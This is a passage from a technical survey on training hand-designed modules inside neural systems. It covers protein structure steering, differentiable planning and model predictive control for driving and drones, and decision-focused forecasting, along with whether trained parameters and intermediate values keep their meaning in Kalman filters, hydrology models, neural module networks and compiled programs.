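### Correcting the samples

*Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026) credits AlphaFold 3 with removing the need for terms that enforce correct chemistry. This is true of the training loss, but AlphaFold 3 still penalizes incorrect chemistry when it ranks its samples. Ranking only chooses among the samples the model has produced, so it cannot help when all of them are wrong.

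The alternative, called guidance or steering, is to correct each sample while the program generates it. Abramson and colleagues mention this method but used repeated sampling instead. After each denoising step, a steered program computes a penalty for broken rules and moves the atoms down its gradient. Suppose two atoms are 2 ångströms apart and must be at least 3 apart. If the penalty is ½(3 − d)², where d is their distance, the gradient for each atom has magnitude 1. A step of 0.5 then moves each atom half an ångström away from the other, so they end up 3 ångströms apart.

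Detecting handedness requires a quantity that changes sign under reflection, such as a · (b × c), where a, b and c are the directions from a central atom to three of its neighbours. This product is 1 when the directions lie along the x, y and z axes, and −1 when c is reversed. A penalty on the wrong sign pushes the third neighbour through the plane of the other two. This is easy early in sampling because the atoms have not settled. An energy relaxation like AlphaFold 2's, applied to a finished structure, would leave the mistake in place, because the atoms would have to pass through a strained, flat arrangement to correct it.

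Steering still doesn't guarantee a valid structure by construction, because the next denoising step can undo a correction and several penalties can pull an atom in different directions. If the output must be valid, the program has to check each final structure and reject any that fail.

### A scaffold or a missing guarantee

The ablations only partly support the view that larger models and more data made the geometry unnecessary, as in the view-synthesis networks that dropped 3D structure. AlphaFold 2 could already do without point attention in 2021 because other parts of the network did the same job. Scale can't explain that result, since the data and the Evoformer were the same. But AlphaFold 3 could drop the rigid residues only after diffusion provided another way to get sharp bonds.

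The other reading is that engineers now have to use checks to restore what the old design guaranteed. The 4.4% rate of handedness errors supports this, but AlphaFold 2 also needed repairs. It relied on a penalty and a relaxation step to join its residues, and it avoided ligand handedness errors only because it didn't predict ligands. For a user who needs only a single protein, the rigid residues guaranteed valid local geometry with little drawback. A drug designer is choosing between a model that sometimes gets a ligand's handedness wrong, which a program can detect from the coordinates, and one that can't predict the ligand at all.

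Checks of this kind cover only rules that someone can write down. The protein cereblon is open when it binds nothing and closes around certain ligands, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases, and repeated sampling doesn't recover the open one. A closed cereblon with no ligand could still pass every chemical check, with perfect bonds, correct handedness and no overlapping atoms. Zhou and colleagues describe a related limit in AlphaFold 2, which maps related sequences to one structure and so can't predict how a harmful mutation changes the shape.

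## Prediction, planning and control trained together

AlphaFold's engineers judged a prediction by how close it came to the true structure. A self-driving car also makes predictions, but an error matters only if it changes what the car does. A two-metre error in predicting another vehicle's position is harmless if that vehicle is on a distant street, but it can make the car swerve if the vehicle is in the next lane.

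Engineers usually divide driving software into modules. A perception module finds other road users, a predictor estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering and acceleration. If engineers train the predictor only on its own accuracy, errors of the same size count equally, whether or not they affect the planner's choice. A single network from camera to steering wheel would avoid this problem, but engineers would lose the intermediate outputs that help them find faults.

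### Sending the planner's cost back to the predictor

*DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) kept the modules but made the planner and controller differentiable. Its predictor, a neural network, outputs 25 possible futures for a nearby vehicle, each with a probability. The hand-written planner generates candidate trajectories along nearby lanes and gives each a cost, which is a weighted sum of five terms: closeness to other vehicles' predicted positions, distance from the goal, distance from the lane centre, angle to the lane, and control effort. The planner picks the lowest-cost candidate, and the controller refines it within the car's steering and acceleration limits.

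Picking the lowest-cost candidate gives no useful gradient, so during training the planner turns the costs into probabilities, as in the smoothed maximum. Suppose the predicted path of another car wrongly cuts into the lane. Staying in the lane then costs 3 and swerving costs 2, so at temperature 1 staying has a probability of 0.27. In the recording, the other car kept to its lane, so staying was the better choice. The training loss is −log 0.27, and its derivative with respect to the cost of staying is +0.73. Gradient descent lowers that cost, and because the planner is fixed, it can do so only by moving the predicted car away from the lane. Implicit differentiation supplies a second gradient, from the controller.

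The group trained on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In each example, one recorded vehicle plays the self-driving car. The predictor takes four seconds of movement as input and predicts the next three seconds for one neighbour. The main measure is the hindsight cost, the cost of the chosen trajectory given what the neighbour really did, so lower is better. The table gives it in hundredths, relative to a planner that ignores the neighbour. The third column shows how badly the predicted probabilities fit the recorded movements.

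| Training of the predictor | Position error | Misfit of probabilities | Hindsight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 1.32 m | 0.42 | −1.61 |
| Prediction, planning and control losses | 1.27 m | 0.38 | −1.86 |
| Same, planning and control weighted five times more | 1.64 m | 0.85 | −1.89 |
| Planning and control losses only | 1.37 m | 8.01 | −1.87 |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | not applicable | −2.25 |

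Joint training improved the hindsight cost by 15.5% and closed 39% of the gap to planning with perfect predictions, without making the predictions less accurate. Giving more weight to prediction errors that matter for planning, without sending gradients through the planner, reached only −1.77 at best. Without the prediction loss, the car planned just as well, but the predicted probabilities became nearly meaningless. Karkus and colleagues attribute this to the planning cost, which ignores how spread out each predicted future is, so nothing in training kept the spread realistic.

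Joint training can also repair a module. In one test the group shifted all the predictor's training targets by one metre, as a mismatch between two teams' software might. With the prediction loss alone, the car planned worse than if it had ignored the neighbour. Adding the planning and control losses reduced the position error from 3.64 to 2.01 metres and returned the hindsight cost to −1.61.

The gains also appeared in ten-second simulations in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and didn't react to the car. The collision term was the same with and without joint training, and most of the gain came from staying closer to the lane, so joint training mainly prevented unnecessary swerving.

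The group also trained the planner's cost weights to imitate human drivers. The weight on control effort fell from 1.00 to 0.63, and the weights on the goal and the lane rose, which are changes an engineer can interpret. The group kept the collision weight fixed for safety, but this guarantees little because the other terms in the cost can outweigh the collision term. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) describes a similar system, which compares the planned trajectory with a human driver's and uses the difference to train both the predictor and the cost function.

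### Model predictive control as a trainable module

DiffStack's controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, it uses a model of the vehicle to predict the next few seconds and searches for the commands that minimize an objective function over that period. It applies only the first command, then measures the vehicle's new state and solves the problem again.

In a one-step example, a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. In the model, a command u moves it by u metres, and the controller minimises (x + u)² + ru², where r is the weight on effort. The best command is −x/(1 + r), which is −0.5 for x = 1 and r = 1. Suppose a human driver would have given −0.8. The derivative of the squared difference between the two commands with respect to r is 0.15, so gradient descent lowers r, and at r = 0.25 the controller matches the driver.

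Real control problems have many steps and nonlinear dynamics. A common solver approximates the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic, solves that simpler problem, and repeats around the new solution until it stops changing. Amos, Jimenez and colleagues (2018), in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, showed that the last approximation is enough to compute exact derivatives. The backward pass solves one more linear-quadratic problem, holding constant any command that is at its limit.

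Like any implicit derivative, this gradient is reliable only if the solver has converged. When a neural network supplies the equations of motion, the solver often fails to converge, and the gradient is then usually wrong. DiffStack discards the gradient whenever its solver does not converge.

Amos and colleagues trained a controller's cost function and model of motion together on a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, using only an expert's commands. Their controllers needed far less data than a plain network. When the controller could not reproduce the expert exactly, this training also beat the classical method of fitting the model to recorded motion. Training on the commands adjusted the model for control rather than for accurate prediction.

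### Drones and cars, compared with plain networks

Reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, needs no expert. It improves a controller by trial and error, using a reward that can depend on abrupt events such as crashing or passing through a gate. *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) combines reinforcement learning with MPC for drone racing. A network takes the drone's situation as input and outputs the cost for the next few steps. An MPC module then uses this cost and the drone's known equations of motion to compute the commands. A second network, the critic, estimates the long-term reward.

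On a real drone, this controller flew at up to 21 metres per second and matched the best plain networks. Romero and colleagues report that it also behaved better in situations outside its training and succeeded more often when they changed the drone's mass, inertia or rotation limits. They credit this robustness to the supplied model. The controller learned faster than the plain network only after they had tuned how much it explored.

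The structure makes each decision slower, because the module solves an optimisation problem where a plain network does a few multiplications. Training solves one in both the forward and backward passes. To reduce the delay, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026), in *CA-AC-MPC*, run the solver on a graphics card, and report equally good simulated lap times with much less computation. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) applies a trainable MPC module to driving and reports that, without constraints, it can express as much as a plain network. The module still needs more computation than a plain network, even with a fast solver for graphics cards.

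*MIND-Stack* (2025) describes a real car whose developers trained the network that estimates its position by passing gradients through a hand-written controller. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead combined a learned controller with a hand-written model of the car, in a system called DIVA. The model includes engine and brake delays and limits on how fast the steering can turn. The researchers measured its parameters in separate tests and kept them fixed, and the loss compares the model's predicted motion with an expert's.

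On a simulated driving benchmark, DIVA scored 86.7 out of 100, compared with 83.3 for a widely used system with a simple hand-tuned controller and 79.6 for a conventional MPC controller. On empty roads with clean routes, however, MPC usually scored highest. MPC follows the whole planned route, so its performance drops more when the far end of a learned planner's route is unreliable.

The controller's gradient could also damage the planner, so Wang and colleagues scaled it down to a tenth before it reached the planner. When they passed it on in full, the average error of the planned route rose from 0.165 to 0.207 metres, and the score on 52 difficult routes fell from 69.3 to 60.7. Blocking it entirely gave 65.5, too close to 69.3 to show a real difference, so most of the benefit in this system came from the new controller rather than from passing its gradient to the planner.

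### A forecast that is no longer a forecast

A stock-ordering example shows why a predictor changes when engineers train it for a decision. Demand at a shop is 100 or 200 units with equal probability. Each unit left over costs 1, and each unit short costs 3. The shop orders whatever number the predictor outputs.

Suppose demand is equally likely to be 100 or 200 units, each leftover unit costs 1, and each missing unit costs 3. A forecaster trained on squared error learns to predict the average, 150. Ordering 150 units leaves 50 over half the time, at a cost of 50, and falls 50 short half the time, at a cost of 150, so the expected cost is 100. Training the forecaster on the ordering cost instead raises its output to 200, because each extra unit between 100 and 200 is equally likely to save 3 or waste 1, which lowers the expected cost by 1.

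| Output | Expected cost of the order | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 too high | 5,000 |

The shop halves its costs, but its forecasts are now never too low and, on average, 50 units too high. Somebody who compares them with sales can't tell whether the forecaster is broken or working as intended. A second product with the same demand but the opposite costs would get a forecast of 100 instead of 200. A manager who uses the forecasts to plan warehouse space will rent too much, and if the cost of a shortage changes, the engineers have to retrain the forecaster.

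Keeping the prediction loss helps only partly. If the engineers add 0.02 times the squared error to the ordering cost, the output settles at 175, which is neither the average demand nor the best order. DiffStack did better with its default weights, which made neither measure worse, but it showed the same conflict when planning had more weight.

Another solution is to forecast probabilities and leave the decision to a separate rule. The forecaster gives 100 and 200 a 50% chance each, and the rule calculates the expected cost of each order and chooses 200. A person can check the probabilities against sales without knowing any costs. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) states that if the forecast is calibrated, so that outcomes occur as often as it predicts, then acting as if it were true is the best policy for anyone who sees only the forecast. But a whole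 distribution is much harder to learn than a single number.

### Wrong models that act well

In the ordering example, training put the cost information into the forecast. Engineers can also leave a wrong model alone and adjust the cost. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can make an MPC controller act optimally. Their adjusted cost for taking action a in state s is

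Q(s, a) − γ × the average of V(next state according to the model).

Q is the true long-run cost of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, V is the lowest long-run cost from a state, and γ discounts future costs. When the controller adds its own estimate of the future cost, the model's prediction cancels, leaving Q.

In the lane example, suppose a command u moves the car by 2.5u metres but the model predicts a move of u, and only the distance from the centre matters. With no weight on effort, the controller gives the command −x, so the car moves from x to −1.5x and swings further out each time. With an effort weight of r = 1.5, the command is −0.4x and the car lands exactly on the centre, although the model predicts that it will stop at 0.6x.

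The theorem requires V to be finite along the path the model predicts under the best policy. It also uses Q, which nobody knows in advance, so Gros and Zanon propose learning the adjusted cost from experience. The theorem proves that a suitable cost exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, asked which models lead to optimal decisions without such an adjustment. A model that gives every action its true long-run value gets both the decisions and the values right. For the decisions alone, it only needs to rank the truly best action first in every state. A model that predicts demand of 200 does this, because it leads to the best order, 200. But it also implies that this order will cost nothing, when the expected cost is 50. The paper proves that the model that fits the data best need not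 give the best decisions. If the shop's cost were the squared difference between order and demand, there would be no conflict, since the best order would be the average demand, 150.

### Guarantees that need an accurate model

Engineers often choose MPC because they can use control theory to prove that it keeps a machine stable and within its limits. The standard proofs apply to the model of the machine. In the lane example, the model predicts that the car will return to the centre with both r = 0 and r = 1.5, so the proof holds for both controllers, even though the real car leaves the road with r = 0.

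The model doesn't have to be perfect, because the command u = −x returns the real car to the centre as long as the command's true effect is between 0 and 2 times u. A guarantee for the real car therefore needs a limit on the model's error, and training the model only for good decisions doesn't provide one.

| Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Commands stay within the motor's limits | A solver that enforces the limits, whatever the model or cost |
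| The car stays on the road | An accurate model, or a known limit on its error |
| The car settles at its target | The same, and a suitable cost |

Gros and Zanon make the same distinction in their controller. Limits on commands can stay fixed, but limits that involve the machine's state have to be learned, because the solver applies them to predicted states. Suppose the edge of the road is 1 metre from the centre and the car is at 0.5 metres. The model predicts that a command of 0.4 will move the car to 0.9 metres, but it actually moves to 1.5. The car leaves the road even though the solver satisfied its limit, just as the safety filters with a misplaced line satisfied theirs.

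A module's accuracy can also change when engineers retrain a neighbouring module. DIVA's team first measured their car model with abrupt test inputs, such as full throttle or constant braking. The trained controller used smoother, moderate throttle, which those tests had hardly covered, and the model overestimated the car's speed in that range. The team corrected 12 numbers in the model using recordings of the controller's own driving, then trained the controller again. In later tests, DIVA also estimated steering errors and unexplained acceleration while driving and compensated for them. It could not do this for tyre friction, which affects the measurements only briefly, when the tyres reach the limit of their grip.

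## Whether parameters and intermediate values keep their meaning

After training on the cost of orders, the shop's forecaster from the last section still outputs a number called demand, but the number no longer predicts sales. Zhang and colleagues, who named the algorithmic alignment gap, distinguish two claims about networks built from algorithms. A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if one description of the algorithm fits it for any values of its weights. It has specific algorithmic interpretability if the description depends on the weights, so a person can tell from their values which operation the network performs.

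Each layer of LISTA, the unrolled solver, has the form of an ISTA step whatever its matrices contain, so anyone can call it a sparse-recovery algorithm without looking at its weights. For the same reason, this generic description does not specify what a particular trained network computes. Step-LISTA's trained parameters are more informative because each one is a step size.

The gap opens during ordinary training, when gradient descent moves the weights wherever the loss falls, even if no recognisable algorithm uses such values.

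### Staying close to an exact algorithm

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it computes a known algorithm exactly. They then fine-tune it on data, adding to the loss a penalty of λ times the squared distance from the starting weights. For example, if a single weight w starts at 1 and the training loss is (w − 3)², it ends at 3 without the penalty, 2.82 with λ = 0.1, and 2 with λ = 1.

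They also give a statistical reason for keeping the weights close to their starting values. If small changes to weights near the starting point change the output only slightly, there is an upper limit on how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data. This limit is roughly proportional to the distance moved divided by the square root of the number of training examples, so halving the distance lowers the limit about as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

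The group tested the method on textures, for which a classical algorithm, the scattering transform, already exists. It slides small wave-shaped filters (wavelets) over an image at several sizes and angles, takes the magnitudes of the responses, filters them again, and averages the results. One part of a texture looks much like another, so averages over a single image estimate properties of that kind of texture, such as how much fine vertical striping it has.

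The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly after training on a small share of the training data and after training on all of it. DTD contains photographs of textures, EuroSAT contains satellite images, and MINC-2500 contains photographs of materials. The last row shows an existing design that keeps the wavelets fixed and trains additional layers between them.

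| Network | DTD, 10% / all | EuroSAT, 0.5% / all | MINC-2500, 0.2% / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 11.1 / 34.1 | 45.4 / 92.0 | 11.9 / 55.4 |
| Fixed wavelets, only the classifier trained | 17.2 / 35.4 | 27.8 / 87.1 | 9.0 / 40.6 |
| Wavelet start, no penalty | 19.3 / 43.3 | 64.8 / 94.5 | 15.6 / 57.2 |
| Wavelet start, λ = 1 | 19.1 / 40.8 | 62.8 / 92.0 | 15.5 / 50.0 |
| Fixed wavelets, trained layers between them | 6.9 / 21.9 | 43.9 / 92.0 | 15.0 / 69.6 |

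Starting from the algorithm helped most when data were scarce. On the smallest training sets, the penalty barely lowered accuracy on DTD and MINC-2500 and lowered it by about 2 points on EuroSAT. On the full sets, it lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on DTD and EuroSAT and 7 on MINC-2500. MINC-2500 is the least texture-like of these datasets, so there was more to gain from changing the weights. The design with additional layers was by far the most accurate there. Its wavelets are still exact, but it has 9.5 million parameters on that dataset, compared with 2.6 million for the fine-tuned network, and wavelet theory doesn't explain what the added layers do.

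The group then checked whether the fine-tuned filters were still wavelets, whose values must add up to zero. Filters that started at random typically failed this test, while those that started as wavelets came much closer to passing, especially with the penalty. The worst filter in each fine-tuned network got worse as the training set grew, though less so with the penalty.

A filter can pass this test without being a wavelet, so Zhang and colleagues also found the Morlet wavelet (a wave that fades out on both sides) closest to each filter and measured the difference between them. Among filters that had moved equally far in training, those that started as wavelets ended much closer to a wavelet. With λ = 1, the angles, frequencies and widths of the matching wavelets barely changed, but without a penalty they changed substantially on three of the four datasets.

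These checks cover only the filters. Fine-tuning also lets the network combine input channels that the original transform keeps separate, so even if the filters are still wavelets, the network may no longer compute the statistics it started with.

### One prediction, many parameter values

The simplest cause of drift, covered in the first section, is that different values can fit the data equally well. If training can adjust both v and g in R = v²/g, the loss depends only on the ratio, so many pairs of values fit the 12-metre throw equally well and neither v nor g is identifiable. Filming more throws doesn't help, because if the network's speeds are all about 8% too low, v² is about 15% too low, and a g that is 15% too low cancels the error on every throw.

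A radar reading of the speed would fix the scale. If the radar gun measures 11.2 metres per second for the 12-metre throw, g has to be 11.2²/12, or 10.45. This is the only value that fits, but it is wrong because the formula leaves out air resistance and only g can compensate for it. So a parameter can lose its meaning because many values fit the data, or because the only value that fits compensates for something missing from the model.

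A flexible network can also hide errors in the module next to it. If a programmer mistakenly fixes g at 5, the network learns to report 71% of the true speed, and every predicted distance is still right. Even with the wrong formula R = 2v, the predictions could be right, since the network could learn to report half the distance instead of the speed. Testing the predicted distances would not catch either mistake, but comparing the network's output with a single radar gun reading would.

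### Kalman filters with trained noise settings

A Kalman filter estimates the state of a moving object, such as the position and velocity of an aircraft, from noisy measurements. At each moment it predicts the next state from a model of the motion, then moves this prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. The size of this correction depends on two matrices, Q for the uncertainty of the motion and R for the noise in the measurements. Engineers usually estimate both from data. If the motion and the measurements are linear and the noise at each moment is independent, among other conditions, setting Q and R to the true noise values gives the smallest possible average squared error.

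Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, instead trained Q and R by gradient descent on the error of the estimated states. Both must be valid noise covariance matrices, so they computed each as LLᵀ from its own trained triangular matrix L with a positive diagonal. The result is valid for any values of the trained numbers.

The researchers originally wanted to show that a neural network could beat the Kalman filter at tracking simulated radar targets. The network beat the standard filter, but the same filter with trained noise settings beat the network. The trained settings also cut the squared error by 18% on videos of pedestrians and by 10% on simulated laser measurements of a car's position.

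To see what training did to R, the group simulated targets that fly straight at constant speed. The radar measures position with a noise of 100 in each direction, and speed towards or away from itself with a noise of 5. The usual estimate recovered these noise levels accurately. Gradient descent raised the noise setting for speed about 13-fold relative to the settings for position, and the squared error on new targets fell from 152 to 84.

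The trained setting is higher because the filter uses the target's direction to predict the speed reading, and it can estimate that direction only from a noisy position. Suppose a target crosses the radar's line of sight at 200 metres per second and the estimated direction is wrong by 0.1 radians. The true speed towards the radar is zero, but the filter predicts about 20 metres per second. Greenberg and colleagues prove that such errors act like extra noise in the speed reading, and that this noise grows with the square of the target's speed. The trained setting therefore reflects both the radar and the filter's own approximation, and an engineer who read it as a property of the radar alone would conclude that the radar was faulty.

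Training also cut the noise settings for position to about a third, but this change has no meaning because only the ratios within R mattered. A weighted average of two thermometer readings works the same way. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2 whether the noise variances are 1 and 4 or 3 and 12. The filter behaved like this average because the simulated targets never changed course. When the group multiplied the whole trained matrix by about three, the position settings matched the true noise again and the results were indistinguishable from before.

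There is no general rule for correcting such settings. In a simplified version of the laser problem, Greenberg and colleagues prove that the best noise setting is lower than the estimated one, the opposite of the radar result. They also find that in the radar problem, estimating the noise from more data could make tracking worse, because the extra data optimized the wrong objective more precisely.

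### Rainfall models with parameters from a network

Hydrologists use bucket models to predict river flow. *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) describes these models as storing water in abstract reservoirs for soil, snow or groundwater and moving it between them by processes such as infiltration and evaporation. Because experts write the equations, a person can trace the water through the model, but the fixed structure fits some river basins poorly.

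In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025), a recurrent network called an LSTM maps a basin's weather and characteristics to the parameters of HBV, an established bucket model. Gradient descent trains the network through HBV's equations. The network can supply one set of parameters for the whole period or a new set as conditions change.

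Suppose a model treats a basin as a single bucket that holds 100 millimetres of water and releases a share k = 0.1 every day, so the river carries 10 millimetres. One day the river carries 20 because rain ran off frozen ground, a process the model doesn't include. With a constant k, the model misses the peak, and a hydrologist can tell that a process is missing. If a neural network can change k daily, it can set k to 0.2 for that day and predict the flow perfectly, but k then no longer describes how fast the ground drains. With no limits on how k varies from day to day, the model could reproduce any record in which the river never carries more water than the bucket holds, since k only has to equal the flow divided by the storage. A real network is less free, because it has to compute k from the weather and the basin's characteristics.

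*Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022) reports that its hybrid model needed some time-varying parameters to match a plain LSTM. The paper warns against using them throughout, because the parameters may then lose their physical significance and the model may become just another form of LSTM. It says the rate at which groundwater drains, for example, should stay constant, and accepts that modellers may eventually have to choose between interpretability and accuracy.

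As long as k stays between 0 and 1, the bucket never releases more water than it contains, whatever the network does. This usefully preserves the water balance, but it doesn't ensure that k represents a drainage rate.

River flow alone can't show whether the parameters kept their meaning. A hydrologist could compare the model's soil water with soil measurements not used in training. Another test is to replace the buckets with a deliberately wrong structure and retrain. If the accuracy hardly falls, the network can compensate for almost any structure, as it did for R = 2v, and the original model's accuracy is weak evidence for its buckets.

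### Modules that don't do what their names say

Some systems combine small trained networks into a separate program for each question. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, a neural module network uses a "find" module to locate the dogs and a "filter" module to pick out the black ones. A "count" module counts both sets, and the program compares the two numbers. A person can read this program, which is one of the main attractions of the approach.

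In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules do what their names describe. They gave the networks correct programs, so that any errors would come from the modules, and trained them on the final answers. Experts marked the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. The agreement score in the table is 1 if a module selects exactly these objects, but the software that proposes objects limits the average score to 0.89.

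| Version | Correct answers | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Flexible "count" module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" with fewer than 300 parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with words taken out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with "find" and "filter" pretrained on labels | 69.6% | 0.36 |
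| Same, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible version answers almost as well as the plain network, but its intermediate outputs are nearly useless. Its "count" module receives the objects' visual features as well as the probabilities from "find", so it can learn to find the objects itself, which leaves "find" with little useful training. A module that only adds up probabilities can't do this, so "find" has to give the right probabilities for the count to be right. However, adding up probabilities is a crude way to count, because 20 objects that each have a 5% probability of being a dog give a count of one dog.

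Information can also leak through the words. The sentence encoder mixes the meanings of neighbouring words, so its representation of "car" in "red car" may already include "red". The "find" module can then look for red cars directly, making "filter" unnecessary. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by blanking out the other words. Even their best version scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are rare in the data.

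On questions about text passages, labels for some of the intermediate numbers and dates raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. They also brought the modules' outputs much closer to the experts', reducing the deviation from 11.2 to 6.5. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the deviation to 8.4. Without a module that picks the longest touchdown, for example, "find touchdown" has to find the longest one itself. In a separate comparison, adding a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly raised the score from 60.8 to 63.5 but also raised the deviation from 6.9 to 9.5.

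Faithful modules sometimes generalise better. When the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions asked for minimums, intermediate labels raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. There was no such benefit on images, where the least faithful version tended to do best on new kinds of programs.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A fixed logical rule has no parameters that training could change, but its inputs can still take on the wrong meaning. In neuro-symbolic systems, a network extracts concepts from an image and a rule derives the answer from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which such a system reaches high accuracy with concepts that don't mean what people intended.

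In one example, a rule accepts a pair of handwritten digit images if both digits are even or both are odd. One network labels the first digit as even or odd, another labels the second, and the rule compares the labels. If both networks swap the labels, so that "even" means odd, the rule still gives the right answer for every pair. Training therefore has two perfect solutions, and the random starting weights determine which one it finds. The swapped solution fails if the rule changes to accept only pairs of even digits.

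Longer training can't fix this, because the loss is zero in both cases. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, formally link shortcuts to the optima of the loss and discuss the limits of two natural remedies. One is to make the system redraw the image from its concepts, so that the concepts have to describe it. This doesn't help in the digit example, because a swapped label contains as much information as a correct one. The other is to label some of the concepts. Here, labels for the first network would be enough, because the second has to agree with it. In a system with many concepts, people would have to label enough of them to rule out every harmful swap. Marconato and Teso conclude that shortcuts are difficult to deal with, which casts doubt on the interpretability of existing systems.

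### Where the meaning held

In some of the systems described earlier, parameters or intermediate values kept their meaning without being constrained to. The matrices in LISTA's deep layers approached the relation that ISTA requires, and Petti and colleagues' aligner produced sensible protein alignments when it fed the contact predictor, though not when it fed AlphaFold. The cost weights in DiffStack's planner also changed in ways an engineer could interpret, but the group had fixed one weight, which set the scale for the others.

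Where parameters and intermediate values kept their meaning, losing it would have raised the loss. An engineer can therefore look for possible drift before training by checking whether a different set of values would produce the same outputs, as with the scale of v and g.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to freeze the module. This keeps its parameters at their original values, but the errors may move into a neighbouring module, as they did when g was fixed at 5. On the texture datasets, training only the classifier on fixed wavelets scored 7 to 17 points lower than free fine-tuning. The table compares freezing with the other measured remedies.

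| Remedy | Change in accuracy | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the wavelets and train only the classifier | −7.4 to −16.6 points | Filters stay exact |
| Fine-tune the wavelets with λ = 1 | −2.5 to −7.2 points | Filters stay close to wavelets |
| Use a simpler "count" module | −1.6 points | Agreement rises from 0.11 to 0.28 |
| Take words out of context | −2.3 points | Agreement rises from 0.28 to 0.33 |
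| Pretrain "find" and "filter" on labels | None | Agreement rises from 0.28 to 0.36 |

Of the remedies, labels reduce accuracy the least, but somebody has to provide them. Subramanian and colleagues used labels from another image dataset that people had already annotated.

Limiting a parameter to a physical range is less restrictive than freezing it. If the engineers keep g between 9.76 and 9.84, which roughly covers the Earth's surface, the speed for the 12-metre throw has to lie between 10.82 and 10.87. A parameter stuck at the edge of its range is also a warning that something is wrong. With the radar reading of 11.2, training would push g against the upper limit, because fitting that reading requires a g of 10.45.

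Another option is to add a learned correction for whatever the formula leaves out, and to penalise its size so that the formula accounts for as much of the data as possible. Suppose the radar gun supplies the speeds, a throw at 10 metres per second lands at 10.2 metres, and one at 20 lands at 35 instead of 40.8 because of air resistance. With R = v²/g + c and an unrestricted correction c, any g fits. For example, g = 5 fits if c is −9.8 for the slow throw and −45 for the fast one. If training minimises the sum of the squared corrections, it gives g = 11.3, with corrections of 1.4 and −0.3. The true value of 9.8 would need corrections of about 0 and −5.8, which have a larger sum of squares.

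The penalty therefore makes g identifiable but not correct, because g absorbs part of the effect of air resistance. Air resistance can only shorten a throw, so the engineers can also require c to be zero or negative, and the best g is then 9.80. The penalty works here only because the engineers know the direction of the missing effect and air resistance hardly affects the slow throw.

### Programs compiled into networks

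Engineers can also write part of a network as an ordinary program. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) presents Cajal, a small programming language whose programs compile into connections between neurons before training. Cajal represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). An if-statement multiplies the result of one branch by the first number and the result of the other by the second, then adds them, so gradients pass through both branches.

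In the first experiment, a network had to return an image of a handwritten 1 unchanged and turn any other digit into a 1. The compiled network has a trained part that decides whether the image shows a 1, a frozen part that copies the image, and another trained part that draws a 1. An ordinary network with the same number of trained weights, 627,200, learned to produce the same 1 for every input. The compiled network consistently did better and, with suitable training settings, copied images of a 1 almost perfectly.

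Training doesn't change how the if-statement combines its branches. But the group's proof that the neurons behave like the program covers only conditions that the compiler produces, such as an exact true or false. A trained part may output (1.3, 4.7) instead. The result is 1.3 times the copied image plus 4.7 times the drawn one, which matches neither branch. The group therefore relies on experiments to judge how compiled neurons behave when connected to trained ones.

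The group looked inside the network to explain one failure, in which it had not copied a 1 that looked rather like a 2. The deciding part had treated the image as a different digit, and when the group corrected that decision by hand, the network copied the image properly. They then added a penalty for wrong decisions to the training loss, which fixed the error on this image. Readable intermediate values are supposed to allow this kind of debugging, but this is only one image, and the group didn't measure how often the decision was right across the test set.

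The second experiment used the rule about two digits being both even or both odd. The compiled rule gives the right answer whether both networks use "true" for even or both use it for odd, so a high score can't show which meaning they learned.

A year later, Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2026) added loops to the language in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*. The new task was to blur an image of the digit n exactly n times. They also trained a control that replaced the compiled program with random numbers but kept the same number of inputs and outputs. The control learned the task about as well as the compiled program, and both did better than an ordinary convolutional network. The compiled program scored best only on a second task, which also needed an if-statement. Much of the benefit on the first task therefore came from the way the parts were connected, not from the program. The group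 measured the loss and the similarity between images, which don't show whether the network counts to seven when it blurs a 7.
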